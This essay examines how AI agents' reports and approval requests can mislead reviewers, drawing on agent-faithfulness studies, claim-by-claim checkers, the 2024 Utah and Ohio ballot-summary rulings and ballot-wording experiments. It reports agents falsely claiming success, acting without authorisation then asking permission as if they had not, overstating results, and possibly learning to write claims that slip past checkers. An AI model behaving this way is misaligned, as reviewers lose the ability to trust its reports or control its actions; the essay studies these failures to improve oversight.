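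A report can be more informative without being longer. When Xu and colleagues gave a model the full record and had it rewrite agents' reports at about the same length, the share of questions that readers could answer rose by about eight percentage points. Telling the model which kinds of facts to include did not detectably raise the share further. The researchers arranged these rewrites after the agents had written their reports, so an agent might not improve as much by revising its own report.

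Instructions can reduce false claims. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary step had already failed, for example because a test program had crashed or an attachment was missing. When asked simply for an accurate and helpful answer, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to disclose limitations and avoid unsupported claims lowered this to 9.3%. A required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action lowered it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

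These results may not carry over to ordinary work. Something had failed in every task, so the study couldn't show whether the format makes agents too cautious when everything has worked. Among the first three models tested, the false claims came mostly from tasks whose prompts demanded a definite choice or told the model to hide the failure, and hardly any came from tasks with neutral prompts. The tasks also left out partial success, where agents in real sessions often go wrong. An agent that passed 225 tests but uploaded its work to the wrong place could fill in the evidence field truthfully and still report that the job was done.

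Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, found a similar but weaker effect in two small open models. In tasks that the agents couldn't complete as requested, adding an instruction to report failures honestly cut false reports of completion from 73.6% to 33.1% in one model and from 57.9% to 37.7% in the other.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) studied agents that had acted without authorisation and then asked for permission as if they hadn't acted yet. Giving the agents the true log before they reported lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%. A four-field format helped some models and made one worse.

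*PRIME* (2026) describes another experiment, in which an agent could see the evidence each conclusion required and a running list of the evidence it had gathered. Its rate of unsupported conclusions rose from 13.0% to 26.7%, and it reported 67 conclusions that contradicted its own list. Adding an outside check that blocked any conclusion without the required evidence reduced the rate to zero. The check requires someone to specify the necessary evidence in advance, which users seldom do for an everyday coding request. But the experiment suggests that builders should not let the agent decide whether its evidence is sufficient.

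### Automatic checkers

A second model can check a report against the log before a person reads the report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the log up to that point, splits the report into claims, and looks for evidence for each one. It also looks for the types of error that the researchers had found in the admitted cases.

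They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports in their random sample. Its precision was 90.93%, so about nine in every hundred alarms were false. Its recall was 86.98%, so it missed about 13 in every hundred unfaithful claims. The same model, given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, had a precision of 78.75% and a recall of 59.71%. A general request to check a report therefore leaves many errors undetected, even with a capable model.

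In one false alarm, an agent ran a standard installation command and reported that this had generated a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there. That would be too strict for most purposes, though a reviewer might want the confirmation if something important depended on the file.

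The recall figure covers only claims that the researchers could confirm or refute from the record, not facts that a report omits. The researchers also warn that agents trained to satisfy a checker may learn to write claims that get past it.

Other checkers have done worse. In *MCAIR*'s experiments, two older models produced many wrong verdicts even when they read agents' full logs. They did about as well, and sometimes better, with only the last 30% of the log, perhaps because the rest distracted them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the task. A builder can reduce this problem by having the checker examine individual claims and cite a log entry for each verdict.

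### Checking a report claim by claim

Reviewers can follow the same procedure by hand for an important decision, or use it to judge an automatic checker's output. It takes less work than reading the log because a typical report contains only a few claims.

Suppose the agent in the database example reports: "I copied all 400 customer records and pointed the website at the new database. The website works with the new data. I left the old database unchanged." The reviewer or checker splits this into four claims. For each action, they look for the logged step that carried it out. For each outcome, they look for a check that confirmed it. If the agent says it left something alone, they search the log for any step that could have changed it.

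| Claim | Kind | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied all 400 records | Action | A copying command that reports 388 successes and 12 errors | Contradicted |
| Pointed the website at the new database | Action | An edit to the website's settings | Supported |
| The website works with the new data | Outcome | No test of the website after the edit | No check found |
| Left the old database unchanged | Action not taken | Only commands that read from the old database | Supported |

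The mark "no check found" means that nobody has checked the claim, not that the claim is false. The website may work, but the reviewer can ask the agent to test it before approving the deletion of the old database. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software presenting a report could add such marks itself.

A check in the record supports a claim in the summary only if it tested what the summary claims. In a case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent repaired an extension for a programming tool and tested whether it would start. The test used a stand-in for the tool and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the extension should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it in the real tool. The test supported only the claim that the extension started with the stand-in, and the agent should have reported that it hadn't checked startup in the real tool.

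The reviewer also needs the whole result of a check. Another agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, but kept only one line of its output. That line contained the number of files checked and a note that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the program had run. A later check found a formatting error.

An agent may also hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, whose actions the software may store in separate records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before they could tell which files an agent had covered. They also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If the main log contains only a subagent's statement that the tests passed, the reviewer still needs the log entry for the test run.

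The reviewer has to go back to the original request to find omissions. If the user asked the agent to move the customers' order histories as well, the log should contain a step that copied them. In this example the log has no such step, and none of the report's four claims is about order histories.

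## Deciding what a summary must say

The agent's report in the database example left out the order histories and the routine commands behind the copying. Comparing the report with the log and the request reveals both omissions but doesn't show which one matters. When someone challenges a ballot summary, judges have to determine which omissions matter by asking whether voters who read it would understand what they were voting on.

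In September 2024, the supreme courts of Utah and Ohio ruled on two such challenges within nine days of each other. Utah's justices cancelled the vote, while a majority in Ohio upheld most of the disputed summary.

### Utah's Amendment D

Voters in Utah can pass laws through ballot initiatives. In July 2024, the state's supreme court ruled that the constitution protects initiatives that reform the government. Legislators could still amend such a law in ways that supported the reform, but to weaken it, they had to show a compelling reason and interfere no more than necessary.

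The Legislature responded in August by proposing Amendment D, which would have removed these limits. The leaders of its two houses wrote the ballot summary, a job that had belonged to nonpartisan staff attorneys until earlier that year. In it, they asked voters whether to change the constitution "to strengthen the initiative process" by making the first two changes in the table below. The other two changes were to ordinary state law and would follow if the amendment passed.

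| Words in the ballot summary | What would have changed |
|---|---|
| "Prohibiting foreign influence on ballot initiatives and referendums" | The constitution would have banned foreign influence, as described |
| "Clarifying the voters and legislative bodies' ability to amend laws" | Legislators would have gained unlimited power to amend or repeal initiatives, while voters' ability to amend laws stayed the same |
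| "Allow Utah citizens 50% more time to gather signatures for a statewide referendum" | Voters would have had 20 more days, as described |
| "Establish requirements for the legislature to follow the intent of a ballot initiative" | A weaker statute would have replaced the protection in the constitution |

Utah's constitution requires the Legislature to submit an amendment to the voters. In *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, Justice Hagen (2024) explained for a unanimous court that a misleading summary breaks this rule because the voters are then deciding a different question. The court asked whether the summary would mislead a reasonable voter about what they were voting for or against. A summary doesn't fail this test just because someone could have written a better one.

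The court took this test from a 1946 case about a county ordinance on fencing farms, in which the ballot offered only the choices "Fence Yes" and "Fence No". The court found that no reasonable voter would have been misled, even though those words left out almost everything about the ordinance, because they were accurate, the county had published the full text, and the fences were the only matter in that election. A very short summary can be good enough if readers already know what it refers to.

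The summary of Amendment D was longer but omitted what Hagen called "a key part of the question". It didn't disclose that the amendment would let legislators repeal any reform voters had passed. Judge Dianna Gibson, who had heard the case first, called this power the amendment's "chief feature" in the Utah Third Judicial District Court's *Ruling and Order* (2024). Both sides had given Gibson sworn statements from citizens about whether the summary had misled them. She set these aside because the test concerns an average voter, so neither court relied on a measurement of what voters understood.

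### How accurate words can still mislead

The legislators' wording made the omission worse. "Clarifying" suggested that the amendment would explain an existing power, when it would have expanded that power. A voter who noticed the phrase would have had little reason to look for a change.

The Legislature defended "strengthen" by pointing to the ban on foreign influence, which arguably would have strengthened the initiative process. Hagen accepted that the word reasonably described the ban. But the sentence also applied it to the other change, which would have given legislators more power to repeal an initiative after it became law. The initiative process is over by then, so that change wouldn't strengthen it.

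The promise to "establish" requirements had a similar fault, because the constitution already required legislators to respect the purpose of government reforms. The new statute would have required this only during the next general session. It would have let legislators judge whether they had complied and depart from the initiative's purpose in order to reduce its costs, and it could have been repealed at any time.

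The Legislature correctly replied that the statute would also cover initiatives that didn't reform the government, so some initiatives would have gained protection. The court still found the description misleading because it mentioned the new protection but not the stronger one that voters would give up. An agent would make the same mistake if it reported creating a new backup without mentioning that it had overwritten the old one.

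The Legislature also argued that voters could learn about the amendment elsewhere. The full text was on government websites and would be posted at polling places, and newspapers had covered the dispute. Hagen answered that a reasonable voter might look for more information if a summary is vague, but is entitled to trust one that appears to describe the measure. Otherwise, voters would have to check every official description.

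When an approval request links to the full log or code change, the link helps a reviewer who suspects that the summary left something out. But if the summary reads "clarify the access rules" and the change gives every employee access to the payroll, the reviewer may see no reason to follow the link.

### The missing publication and the cancelled vote

The Legislature had also broken a rule unrelated to the quality of the summary. Utah's constitution requires it to publish the full text of an amendment in newspapers across the state for two months before the election. The Legislature had posted the text online and, after the opponents sued, bought space in 35 newspapers for a single week.

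The amendment had an inaccurate summary and had not been published in the newspapers for the required two months, and either fault alone was enough to stop it. An approval process likewise needs both an accurate summary and access to the full record.

Gibson ruled on September 12, the last day the state could send ballot proofs to the printer. Reprinting later could have cost up to $3 million. Gibson therefore let officials print the amendment on the ballot but ordered them not to count the votes, and the supreme court upheld the order on September 25. The Legislature could still propose the same amendment for the 2026 election if it followed the rules.

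The Utah courts did not treat a yes vote on a misleading summary as consent to the amendment. A builder can adopt the same rule. If a summary turns out to be materially wrong, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again. But the courts acted before the votes were counted, while an agent may act seconds after a person approves. The rule therefore only helps if someone finds the error before the agent acts or can reverse the action.

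### Ohio's Issue 1

In Ohio, a commission of elected officials draws the electoral districts. The state's supreme court rejected its maps seven times for breaking the constitution's rules on fairness. Issue 1, a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens, would have given the job to 15 members of the public: five Republicans, five Democrats and five people who were neither. It would have barred politicians and lobbyists from serving.

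Under Issue 1, the share of districts favouring each party had to be within three percentage points of that party's share of recent statewide votes. If Republicans had won 55% of the votes cast for the two main parties, between 52% and 58% of districts would have to favour them. The amendment's stated purpose for this rule was to "ban partisan gerrymandering". Gerrymandering usually means drawing districts to give one side an unfair advantage.

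The Ohio Ballot Board, which writes the state's ballot summaries, described the redistricting commission proposed in Issue 1 as "required to gerrymander". The board's chair, Secretary of State Frank LaRose, also sat on the commission that Issue 1 would abolish. His draft had used "manipulate". In *Ohio's fall redistricting issue sparked a fight over one word*, Associated Press reporter Smyth (2024) describes gasps from the audience when the board changed the word to "gerrymander".

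The board's majority also complained about omissions. The sponsors had proposed a 220-word summary of a 26-page amendment, while the board's own summary ran to three pages. According to the Ohio Senate's *Ohio Ballot Board Sets Clear Ballot Language for November's Constitutional Amendment*, the sponsors' version concealed the criteria for drawing districts. The complaint was fair, since those criteria determine what the maps look like.

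The sponsors sued. Ohio's constitution allows the court to reject a summary only if it would "mislead, deceive, or defraud the voters". In the Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Bd* (2024), the majority applied this standard in four steps:

1. **Accuracy.** A statement fails if it would lead a reasonable voter to a false conclusion about the amendment.
2. **Omissions.** An omission is material if it makes the text unfair or inaccurate.
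3. **Argument.** The summary may not try to persuade voters. But wording does not count as improper argument if it is accurate and concerns a subject in the amendment.
4. **Combined effect.** The court considers all the defects together and asks whether they would mislead voters.

The sponsors had challenged eight of the summary's ten sections, and the majority found defects in two. Section five stated that citizens could sue over a map only by challenging the "proportionality standard", but they could also sue under rules about where incumbents live and when certain senators' terms end. A voter who relied on the summary would have misunderstood when the courts could step in.

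Section eight stated that Issue 1 would limit citizens' right to express their opinions to the commission. The majority considered this accurate, because the amendment barred people from contacting commissioners privately about the maps. But the amendment also required at least ten public hearings and an online portal for comments, and the board had mentioned neither. In a 2012 case, the court had let a board leave out public participation altogether, but this time the board had raised the subject and told voters only about the restrictions.

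The majority ordered the board to correct both sections but let it choose the new wording. Section eight of the final text, published in the Ohio Secretary of State's *Proposed Amendment to the Ohio Constitution* (2024), still begins with the limit on citizens' rights, but then mentions the meetings, hearings and portal.

The ruling on section eight gives a useful rule for agents. A summary can leave out a minor subject, but if it mentions one, it has to include whatever would change the reader's impression. An agent that reports 225 passing tests also has to report the three that failed.

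### The dispute over "required to gerrymander"

The majority began its defence of the word "gerrymander" by citing dictionaries. Some define it as seeking an unfair advantage, while others mention only an advantage for one group. The majority combined these definitions and described gerrymandering as drawing boundaries to give an identifiable group a political advantage at the expense of neutral criteria, such as keeping districts compact. It also noted that the US Supreme Court had used "bipartisan gerrymander" for a plan meant to match both parties' statewide strength.

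The majority reasoned that Issue 1 fitted this definition because the commission would have to put proportionality ahead of compact districts and intact communities. Some districts would favour Republicans and others Democrats. The existing constitution also mentioned proportionality, but only required officials to attempt it.

The sponsors pointed out that the amendment's text declared a ban on gerrymandering. Ohio's attorney general had approved, as fair and truthful, a summary that repeated this claim. The majority replied that the amendment's description of itself didn't settle what its rules would do. Reviewers should apply the same principle to agents. If an agent calls a command a "safe cleanup", reviewers still need to know what the command deletes.

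Justice Brunner answered for the three dissenters that, beyond its label, the amendment explicitly banned plans that favour one party and disfavour others, which a rule matching seats to votes is meant to prevent. In 2022 the court had described gerrymandering as an abuse of power that exaggerates the strength of the favoured party's voters.

Brunner also found that the summary contradicted itself. Its first section warned that Issue 1 would repeal existing "protections against gerrymandering", but those protections also included a goal of proportionality. If pursuing proportionality is gerrymandering, the existing rules could hardly protect voters from it. Brunner wrote that, under the majority's distinction, current law would require attempted gerrymandering.

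Justice Donnelly argued that accurate wording can still be improper argument. To show this, Donnelly listed true but unflattering facts about LaRose and the justices in the majority, then pointed out that readers would recognise the list as an attempt to persuade them. Donnelly also criticised the majority for judging phrases one at a time instead of asking what the whole summary implied.

The dissenters seem to have the better argument about ordinary readers. "Gerrymander" can mean what the majority said it means, but a voter would need to know some constitutional law to think of that meaning. Someone who knows the word mainly as an accusation would conclude that Issue 1 required unfair maps. By the majority's own first step, the court should have asked whether that conclusion was false.

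The majority's ruling on section eight also fits poorly with its third step. The majority accepted that the restriction was real and that the amendment dealt with it, yet found that the board had "drifted into argumentation" by leaving out the hearings. If omissions can turn an accurate statement into an argument, then accuracy and relevance aren't enough to rule out argument.

### What the result cannot show

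Ohioans rejected Issue 1 by 53.7% to 46.3%, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Issue 1, Establish the Citizens Redistricting Commission Initiative (2024)*. Some voters misunderstood the summary. *Anti-Gerrymandering Groups Warn That Ohio's Ballot Language Is Misleading Voters* (Nichanian, 2024) describes Songgu Kwon, who went to vote for an independent commission, voted no after reading the ballot, and discovered the mistake after leaving the polling station. A spokesperson for the opposing campaign replied that people who planned to vote yes, read the summary and voted no "are not confused".

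Each explanation may be true of some voters. Some may have learned from the summary that the commission would put party balance ahead of compact districts, and sincerely changed their minds. A count of people who switched would include both these voters and voters like Kwon.

The measure lost by 405,589 votes. If about 203,000 people, or 3.7% of those who voted on it, had switched from no to yes, it would have passed. The wording could plausibly have affected that many people, but nobody knows whether it did.

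An October poll had put the yes side more than 20 points ahead, but Nichanian notes that it described Issue 1 to respondents as a measure that would "ban partisan gerrymandering". That wording could have raised support in the poll, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the poll and the result, if any, came from the official summary on the ballot.

Other influences worked both for and against the measure. Donald Trump and the state's Republican leaders opposed it, and Ohioans had already rejected similar commissions in 2005 and 2012. But supporters raised $43.43 million and opponents $7.54 million, according to Ballotpedia. To find out how much the wording mattered, researchers would have to show comparable voters different summaries of the same measure, as some experiments have done. Utah has no result to compare because officials didn't count the votes.

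### Why the courts reached opposite results

The legal standards don't explain much of the difference. Both courts asked what a reasonable voter would conclude, and Gibson quoted Ohio's 2012 test for material omissions in the Utah ruling. The burden of proof was higher in Ohio, where challengers needed clear and convincing evidence. Utah's challengers only had to show that they were likely to win, because they were asking for an order to protect them while the case continued.

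Both courts also promised to respect the officials who had written the summaries. Utah's justices agreed that judges shouldn't "split hairs", but Ohio's majority largely left the choice of words to the board. Justice Pat DeWine, who was in that majority, wrote in a law review essay quoted by Nichanian that the court polices "only the outer boundaries of the board's discretion".

The larger difference was in how the judges read the wording. The Ohio majority examined each phrase separately and upheld any that had a defensible meaning. Hagen wrote that the decision didn't depend on whether particular words, in isolation, could plausibly fit the amendment. "Strengthen" could fit if it referred only to the foreign-influence ban, so the Legislature would have had a better chance of keeping that word under the Ohio majority's method.

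It might still have lost, because its most serious fault was an omission. Defining "clarifying" would not have told voters that legislators could repeal their reforms. It is easier to show that a fact is missing than that a word has only one fair meaning. Ohio's summary did mention the rule on proportionality, but in hostile language, and the judges disagreed about whether that language was false.

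But Ohio's summary also omitted that Issue 1 would bar elected officials from the commission, which was the sponsors' main purpose. The majority considered this immaterial because the ballot title described the commission as "not elected" by voters. That description doesn't rule out politicians, since an official elected to one post can be appointed to another. Under Gibson's test, a court could reasonably have called the bar on elected officials the chief feature of Issue 1.

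The judges may also have made a difference. Ohio's four Republican justices formed the majority and its three Democrats dissented, while Utah's five justices were unanimous. Derek Clinger, a lawyer who has argued ballot cases in Ohio, told Nichanian that the main lesson was how much it matters who sits on the court. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the judges' politics from the effect of the differences in the summaries.

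An approval process should follow Utah's approach and ask what the summary as a whole would lead a reasonable reviewer to believe. Ohio's first two steps help find particular faults, but its third step lets too much through. Courts defer to ballot officials partly because judges don't want to take over the work of another branch of government. Utah's legislative leaders accused Gibson of doing that, calling the ruling a "policy-making action from the bench", according to ABC News' *Ruling blocks big changes to Utah citizen initiatives but lawmakers vow appeal*. An agent has no comparable authority, so a reviewer who finds its wording doubtful can require better wording.

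### What an agent's summary must disclose

The list below is an inference from the two courts' reasoning, not a rule that either court laid down, and neither court was considering software. The list applies to actions important enough to submit to a person for approval. Its examples come from the request to delete the old customer database.

| What to disclose | Support in the two cases | Example |
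|---|---|---|
| The main effect | Utah's summary omitted the amendment's chief feature | The agent will delete the old database |
| What the action deletes or replaces | Utah's summary announced a new protection without mentioning the stronger one it would replace | The 12 records that failed to convert exist only in the old database |
| What the user can't undo | Gibson noted that Utah's citizens couldn't reverse the amendment themselves | The agent has found no backup |
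| Who is affected | Utah's summary wrongly implied that the amendment would change voters' powers | Twelve customers would lose their accounts |
| Access gained | Amendment D gave legislators new power over voters' laws | The agent needs administrator access to a server that also holds billing data |
| Departures from the request | Voters must receive the amendment that the Legislature passed, not a different question | The agent hasn't moved the order histories |
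| What the agent assumed or left unchecked | Voters are entitled to trust a summary without checking it themselves | Nobody has tested the website with the new data |

The cases support the first two items most strongly. The third rests on a brief remark by Gibson, who pointed out that only the Legislature can propose constitutional amendments in Utah. If voters regretted their choice, they would need the Legislature's help to reverse it. Reversibility matters even more with agents, because a deleted database may be impossible to restore.

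A summary should list any access the agent would gain separately, because the consequences may come later. Amendment D would have let legislators repeal initiatives whenever they chose, though it wouldn't have repealed any by itself. Likewise, an agent that obtains an administrator password may change nothing at first, so a summary that lists only immediate changes would leave out the main effect of approving the request.

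The last two items depend more on how agents differ from ballots. An agent may have departed from the plan that a person approved, or may be reporting on files it never opened. The reviewer can't take either possibility into account without knowing about it.

A summary can include all seven items and still hide the most important one. Ohio's board put the full membership of the new commission in a section of more than 300 words about how to select the members. Brunner suggested that the section would make readers' eyes glaze over. An agent should therefore start with the main effect, state any permanent loss soon after, and leave routine steps in the log.

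The agent also shouldn't treat the list as a form to fill in with "none". If it writes that nobody else is affected, that claim needs support in the record like any other. If it hasn't looked, it should write that it doesn't know. Six empty headings don't help a reviewer, and for a small action one sentence may cover everything material.

Utah's justices preferred a general test to a fixed requirement for a similar reason. The plaintiffs wanted them to adopt a Florida rule that requires telling voters whenever an amendment takes away a fundamental right. The justices declined because their general test, whether an omission would mislead a reasonable voter, already covered such cases. A builder can use the same test to catch what the list misses, by asking whether reviewers who learned the omitted fact after approving could reasonably object that they had agreed to something else.

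For the database, the agent could write:

> Delete the old customer database? I can't undo this, and I found no backup. The new database holds 388 of the 400 customer records. The other 12 failed to convert, so those customers would lose their accounts. I also haven't moved the order histories, which you asked me to do, so they would be lost. I need administrator access to the server, which also holds billing data. I haven't tested the website with the new database.

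This summary takes less than half a minute to read, and most reviewers would refuse the request until the agent had moved the missing data. The same reviewers might well approve "Finish the migration by removing the old database?", even though every word of it is defensible.

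## Wording the summary so that it does not steer the decision

A summary can disclose every material fact and still steer the decision through its wording. Researchers have measured this effect mostly by testing different descriptions of the same ballot measure.

### How far wording can move votes

Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, asked 828 people to vote yes, vote no or abstain on a ballot question about banning same-sex marriage. Some saw the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" and others saw "Protect Marriage". About 39% voted yes under the first title and slightly more than 50% under the second, according to The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*. That difference would have changed the result.

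Few people switched sides. The ballot title mostly affected whether people voted at all, and it most influenced those who were unsure about the issue. It had little or no effect on people with a college education. A permission prompt has no equivalent of abstaining, so we can't tell from the experiment how a reviewer who would have left a ballot question blank would respond.

"Protect Marriage" states a purpose that few people would oppose, but not what the measure does. The other title describes the measure's effect, although "eliminate" and "right" are hardly neutral. Hastings and Cann argue that every title frames the issue, so its writer can only try to limit the influence.

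Wording can also steer a decision through status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer whatever already exists. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned people different wordings of five policies affecting minority rights. The wording changed the share of yes votes by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most.

Voters may not know what the status quo is. In 2016, Pennsylvanians voted on whether to raise the retirement age for judges. In *Ballot Initiatives*, Yost describes a poll that randomly gave registered voters one of three versions of the question. With the wording on the November ballot, 64% would have voted yes, compared with 45% with the wording the state had planned to use in May and 37% with a plain version the pollsters wrote.

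Yost thinks the main reason is that the November wording left out the current retirement age. Someone who didn't know judges already had a retirement age could easily have thought the measure would introduce a limit, when it would have let judges stay longer. The differences of 19 and 27 points are the largest in these experiments, but they probably come more from omitting a material fact than from the tone of the question.

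The measure passed by only 51% to 49%. Yost suggests that voters learned what the ballot left out from news about the court dispute over its wording. A poll can differ from an election for many other reasons, but later experiments have tested whether outside information weakens the effect of wording.

### When other information weakens the effect

In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters had to decide whether the legislature could end a state of emergency without the governor's approval. Republican officials complained that the official question was biased. Yost also criticised its legal language and loaded phrases, such as "removing the existing check and balance". In a new poll, some people read the official question and others a plain version, and half of each group also received background information about emergency declarations. Yost, in *Ballot Initiative Experiment*, gives the share who would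 have voted yes:

| | Without background | With background |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Official wording** | 25% | 37% |
| **Plain wording** | 42% | 42% |

The background information reduced the gap between the wordings from 17 points to 5, but it made no difference to people who read the plain version. We can't tell how much of the original gap came from the loaded phrases and how much from the difficult language. The Journalist's Resource also reports that Shulman and colleagues studied 240 Ohio voters and found that people who know little about a measure are more likely to approve it when the wording is simple.

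In 2010, Burnett and Kogan showed 6,101 people differently worded measures on same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion. Burnett told The Daily Signal (*Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*) that they had picked subjects on which most voters' opinions should have been hard to move, but that simple changes to the text still had significant effects. Some participants also saw endorsements from well-known interest groups, and the wording affected them much less. An endorsement helps people work out whether a measure fits their views, even though it reveals nothing about the measure's contents.

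In a smaller experiment two years later, Burnett and Kogan placed a prominent link to the full text just below the summary, and only 6% of participants clicked it. A builder should expect many reviewers to ignore a link to the action log in the same way.

### The misprinted ballots in Fresno County

Burnett told The Daily Signal that we can never know whether wording decided a real election, because we can't hold the same election twice. A mistake in Fresno County, California, nearly provided that test in November 2010.

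Proposition 23 would have suspended California's law on greenhouse gas emissions. Jerry Brown, the state's attorney general, drafted the ballot wording, and the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association challenged it in court. The association reported that the judge called the wording "false", "misleading" and "prejudicial".

Legal Planet's *Judge Orders Changes in Ballot Language for Proposition 23* (2010) lists several changes the judge ordered. The judge replaced "major polluters" with "sources of emissions", and changed Brown's statement that the state would "abandon" the law to say "suspend". The ballot title had referred to suspending "air pollution control laws", as if the measure covered all of them, so the judge limited the title to the implementation of a single law.

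A court also ordered changes to the wording of Proposition 22, which concerned how tax revenue was divided between the state and local governments. Fresno County failed to make the changes to either measure. Its ballots for 380,000 voters still had the phrase "major polluters", according to Election Updates' *Fresno County ballot language error* (2010). The Proposition 23 campaign demanded that the county reprint all its unsent ballots, as The American Spectator's *New Election for Calif. Prop. 23?* reports. The election went ahead with the old wording in Fresno and the corrected wording elsewhere in the state.

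*Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) used the error to compare how the two wordings affected real votes. It found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, which had attracted little attention, but had no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, where both sides had campaigned hard. The study also tested the same wordings in a survey in an area where neither measure was prominent, to help separate the influence of the campaigns from that of the text.

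This is valuable evidence because the voters were making a real decision and didn't know they were part of a study. But they weren't randomly assigned to Fresno, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the wording from other differences between Fresno and other counties. The original wording of Proposition 22 may also have been more slanted than that of Proposition 23. The press reported the "major polluters" error shortly before election day, so some voters may have been wary. A small effect can also fail to reach statistical significance. Even so, the contrast between the two measures is consistent with the experiments in which a little outside information weakened the influence of wording.

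### Two European referendums

Beach, Fenger and Senninger (2025), in *Campaigns do matter*, tested the effect of a campaign more directly. In 2022, Danes voted on whether to end their country's exemption from the European Union's defence policy. They ran the same experiment on 3,295 people five to six weeks before the vote and on a separate group of 3,254 in the last week. A control group read no argument, and the others read a short argument for or against ending the exemption. Each argument described either what Denmark would gain from that choice or what it would lose from the opposite one.

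Early in the campaign, a warning about the consequences of voting no raised support for the change by 5.7 percentage points. A warning about the consequences of voting yes lowered it by 4.7 points, although the margin of error for that estimate just included zero. Arguments about gains had little effect in either direction. By the last week, none of the four arguments had a significant effect on voters overall.

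One warning, about the dangers of voting yes, backfired. The media had widely discredited it by the end of the campaign, and reading it then made more educated people 11.3 points more likely to support the change. The researchers suspect that these voters concluded the no side lacked a better argument.

Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues (*Reality Bites*, 2015) tested arguments, party endorsements and a combination of the two in the week before a bitterly contested 2010 Swiss referendum on deporting foreigners who commit certain crimes. They found no robust overall effect from any of these. People tended to move towards the position of the party they already supported, whichever side's message they had read.

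These two studies show that framing has a limited effect on people who already know the arguments. They are less informative about small changes in wording, because the messages they tested gave voters reasons to choose one side. But a single loaded word probably has little effect if a full argument has none in the last week of a campaign.

### Which voters a reviewer resembles

A person who gets a permission prompt mid-task is in much the same position as a Fresno voter reading about Proposition 22. They probably have no settled opinion on whether the agent should delete a particular folder, and nobody has argued against deleting it. If they haven't followed the agent's work, most of what they know about the request comes from the agent.

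A plan the user has discussed with the agent at length is more like Proposition 23. The user knows what they asked for, may know the software well and has had time to form an opinion. Calling a plan "streamlined" is unlikely to persuade a developer who has already decided that it removes too much.

Many people who review agents' work are well educated, but their education may not protect them from being steered by wording. Although Hastings and Cann found little effect on people with a college education, the result came from a single political question, and these participants may just have had firmer opinions about marriage. Such opinions wouldn't help a reviewer judge an unfamiliar request from an agent.

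Familiarity with a subject isn't a reliable defence either. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were true, including claims that a model had reworded in styles such as emotional or authoritative. The style affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. The differences appeared among people who rated themselves familiar with the topic but not among those who knew little about it, the opposite of what the ballot experiments would suggest. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Among the familiar participants, the original wording of the false claims also persuaded more often than chance, while the authoritative version didn't.

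None of these experiments involved approving an agent's action, so their effect sizes don't apply directly to reviewers. Wording probably matters most for prompts about unfamiliar details and for reports on work the reviewer hasn't followed, and less for plans the reviewer helped to shape.

A second model that reviews requests in place of a person may also be sensitive to wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as lives lost. The models could open up to four of seven cards with further information. The difference in how often a model chose the safe option under the two descriptions stayed within 10 percentage points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and for two models it ranged from 28 to 66 points.

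In the same study, students' choices differed by 19 points between the two descriptions when they had opened one card or none, and showed no clear difference when they had opened more. This doesn't show that the information protected them, because the students decided how many cards to open and each topic appeared with only one of the wordings. The researchers also cite work by Ge and colleagues in which this kind of framing had little effect on reasoning models. A builder can test a particular automatic check by submitting the same harmful request in both wordings.

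### How models reframe what they summarise

Officials and researchers wrote the ballot texts, but a model usually writes an agent's summary, and models can change a text's tone when they summarise it. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found such a change in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models they tested.

An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes how the researchers had models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the cases where the two labels differed.

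This measure is rough. One of the paper's referees objected that it puts each text in a single category, although many texts mix praise and criticism. A summary that slightly changed the emphasis of such a text could move it from positive to neutral, and this would count the same as a summary that turned a complaint into a recommendation.

The models in the study are also much weaker than those that now run the leading agents, but the newer models that Alessa and colleagues described in their replies to the referees don't seem to have done better. Gemma-3-27B changed the tone of 26.5% of product reviews and 41.9% of interviews, and Qwen3-4B changed 27.8% and 45.9%. Most of the older models changed around 15% of the reviews and between 22% and 25% of the interviews.

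When models summarised product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which toned down the praise. But those models were summarising other people's opinions, whereas an agent may be reporting on its own work. In the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, the most common type of unfaithful claim was overstated success.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study of whether a change of tone affects decisions, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The researchers had deliberately chosen examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. In tests from an earlier version of the study, only about 1% to 2% of review summaries made that particular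 change. The 32-point difference therefore shows how much a summary can influence decisions when it reverses the message, not the effect of a typical summary.

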